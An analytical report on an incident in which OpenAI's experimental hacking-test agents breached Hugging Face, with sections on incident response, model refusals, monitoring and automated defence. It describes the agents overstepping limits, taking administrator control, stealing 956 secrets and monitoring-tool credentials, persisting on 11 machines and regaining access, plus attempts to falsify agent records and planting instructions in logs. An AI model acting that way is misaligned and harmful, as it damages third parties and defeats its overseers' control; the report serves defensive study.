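The outage on July 4 led to another investigation, and on July 5 responders found that agents had administrator control of the package service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed hacking tests on July 7. According to its August report, the leaders of incident response did not yet understand why the messages between agents mattered.

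At 12:03 on July 19, a tool detected unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service. That alert finally led responders to begin stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets in OpenAI's central store, took full control of a server and created a new administrator account.

### The credentials that linked the two cases

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

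Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from the agents' storage account at Organization 1. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. According to Willison's account of OpenAI's Black Hat talk, OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

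A match like this is strong evidence, because long random keys don't coincide by chance. It is not quite conclusive, since the agents had found some of their Hugging Face tokens in public places, where a second intruder could have found them too. That was unlikely, though, because Hugging Face's investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service and the same account at Organization 1.

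If Hugging Face had already found such details by July 17, the companies might have made the connection that day by comparing them. Companies are reluctant to send each other lists of stolen credentials, but they can compare fingerprints, which are short codes computed from each key. If the keys are long and random, nobody can work them out from the codes.

Cardiet points out that attribution depended on OpenAI coming forward. The agents had moved their commands between public services and left no sign of a known criminal group. If OpenAI had deleted its files or stayed silent, Hugging Face would still have had the name of the package service but might have concluded that an intruder had taken over OpenAI's server as well.

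### Why the hosted models refused

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with hosted models, which run on a provider's machines with safeguards that can block dangerous requests. noze and Hatagale identify the models as Claude Opus and Fable. To reconstruct the attack, the models had to read real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards blocked much of this work. A request to explain an exploit looks much the same whether it comes from a victim or an attacker.

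The company switched to GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. It is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. According to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the company used GLM-5.2 to work out how the agents had disguised their data, using a key they had left in the logs, and to decode most of it. Running the model in-house also kept the credentials in those logs inside the company.

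### Restrictions and access for defenders

SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed* argues that a defensive model is of little use in an incident if it refuses to process malicious software or stolen credentials. Hugging Face had this problem, but the safeguards behind such refusals exist for a good reason. Intruders have already persuaded Claude to help by claiming to do legitimate security work, and they could just as easily claim to be investigating a break-in. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

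Attackers can download open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 too, so stopping a hosted model from decoding logs that GLM-5.2 can decode offers little protection. Restricting abilities that open-weight models lack offers more. Providers could therefore let their models explain commands that have already run, and keep tighter limits on writing new exploits. These uses overlap, because a good explanation of an exploit may help someone reuse it.

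Another approach is to check who is using the model and relax its filters for approved security teams. OpenAI does this through a trusted-access programme, which Hugging Face joined after the attack. Cardiet observes that OpenAI's test agents had also run with reduced refusals. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a model that reads logs for an investigator doesn't need a network connection or working credentials.

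A programme like this helps only if the company joins before it needs help. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, argues that a process for granting exceptions is no substitute for an open-weight model that the company has already tested. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, makes the same recommendation. The test should use real attack material, because a model that answers general security questions may still refuse to work with an actual exploit.

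Marlow has neither the hardware nor the staff to run a large model. It could pay an incident-response firm to have one ready, but it would have to trust that firm with its logs. Larger companies are cooperating on tools. Futurum's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* reports that 37 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, formed the Open Secure AI Alliance soon after OpenAI's disclosure, and that Nvidia made a software framework freely available. Futurum describes the alliance as a standards effort, so it may do more for shared tools than for access to restricted models.

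### Removing the agents

Hugging Face cut the agents' network access, closed the two dataset flaws, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. Each step closed a different way back in. The agents had set up self-restarting programs on 11 machines, so deleting the programs one at a time would not have removed them. Blocking one of the agents' command channels only moved the traffic to another. Hatagale reports that one stolen secret exposed 136 keys, which helps explain why Hugging Face also replaced credentials as a precaution.

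The agents had scattered pieces of test code across the company's systems, and the security team had trouble telling them from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the team rebuilt every system it had doubts about, roughly a third of the infrastructure. Rebuilding was expensive, but the alternative was to examine every fragment and risk misjudging one.

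In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down six programs that the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Removing only the account behind the first alert would have left the agents with many others.

On July 19, agents regained control using a signing key. By OpenAI's dates, they had stolen it on July 13, a week after the company's earlier clean-up. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) criticises that clean-up for leaving the key behind, but it seems more likely that nobody noticed the second theft, so nobody knew the key needed replacing.

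Only OpenAI could halt the agents themselves. On July 20 it blocked ExploitGym from running, and by July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work using the experimental models. On July 29 it shut down a version it had missed from the same family. An operator can't stop a model quickly without a complete list of where it is running.

### When the source belongs to someone else

Hugging Face could block the agents but not stop them at their source. A victim in this position can ask hosting companies to suspend the machines and accounts involved, and model providers to look for matching activity. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its public disclosure prompted OpenAI's first call, though the call didn't reveal the link.

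Each of these organisations sees only part of the attack. Modal could see a customer's container, and Organization 1 could see a customer's storage account, but neither had an obvious reason to connect the two. A request to either is more likely to succeed if the victim supplies exact times, addresses and account names.

Hugging Face reconstructed much of the attack from logs on the launchpad, another victim's machine at Modal. It retrieved them during what Schneier's extract calls a "counter-intervention". A defender who enters a third party's machine without permission may break the same law as the attacker, and could disrupt the owner's work or destroy evidence. It is usually safer to ask the host to preserve the logs and disconnect the machine.

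### OpenAI's thirty-minute targets

OpenAI has expanded a system of monitors that check its agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around security. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging something concerning. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

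Under that rule, the test on June 27 would probably have stopped, because responders had confirmed that the scanning was real. If staff had met both targets after the 12:03 alert on July 19, the tests would have stopped by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. However, OpenAI has not shown how often it meets these targets.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI has since used the incident to improve its searches for this kind of behaviour, and a monitor tuned with knowledge of an attack ought to detect that attack. A fairer test would be to try it on unfamiliar attacks and count how often it pages staff about harmless runs. Even if the claim is right, an extra day's warning might not have been enough, since OpenAI already had two weeks' warning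 from the June alert.

The monitors also depend on accurate records. OpenAI says it observed attempts to falsify an agent's actions, but that none affected the logs its monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the faked results METR found in some transcripts, unless the monitors read a different record. Only an operator can monitor an agent's reasoning, so Hugging Face could not have used this defence.

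### Letting software respond

OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test if nobody responds to an alert. Ending a test by mistake would waste some research time, but a defending agent that wrongly disconnects a live website prevents customers from using it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Marlow has 2,000 legitimate sessions a day and its defending agent wrongly flags 0.1% of them, which makes two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. Suppose also that Marlow would otherwise suffer one $200,000 break-in a year. If the defending agent has a 90% chance of stopping it, the agent saves an expected $180,000 a year.

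| Automatic response | Cost of each false alarm | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one token | $20 | $14,600 |
| Take the website offline | $1,000 | $730,000 |

These figures clearly justify revoking tokens automatically, but not taking the website offline. If the agent raised a tenth as many false alarms, automatic shutdowns would cost $73,000 a year and would also be worthwhile, but revoking a token would still be cheaper if it stopped the intruder equally well.

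Defending agents already save time on the earlier steps. Elastic, which sells the software involved, says its own security team has cut the time to assess an alert from 30 minutes to under three. Reading alerts requires few permissions, but an agent that can revoke any key and disconnect any machine holds one of the most dangerous credentials in the company.

A defending agent could misuse its credential by mistake. In the Alias Robotics experiments, defenders made every server on a network unreachable, and one defender locked itself out. An intruder could also trick the agent into causing an outage by making ordinary traffic look like an attack or by planting instructions in the logs the agent reads. The intruder could also steal the credential, as OpenAI's agents did with the credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

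Marlow could reduce these risks by giving the defending agent its own account, which can revoke a token or isolate a machine but cannot delete data or create credentials. Staff would need separate access that the agent can't revoke. Marlow could also limit how many machines the agent may isolate without approval, which can prevent an outage but can also delay a necessary response. The OpenAI agents eventually ran code on 41 Hugging Face workers, and a defending agent limited to two machines an hour would have needed more than 20 hours to isolate them all. When the agent reaches the limit, it should page someone who can approve the rest at once.
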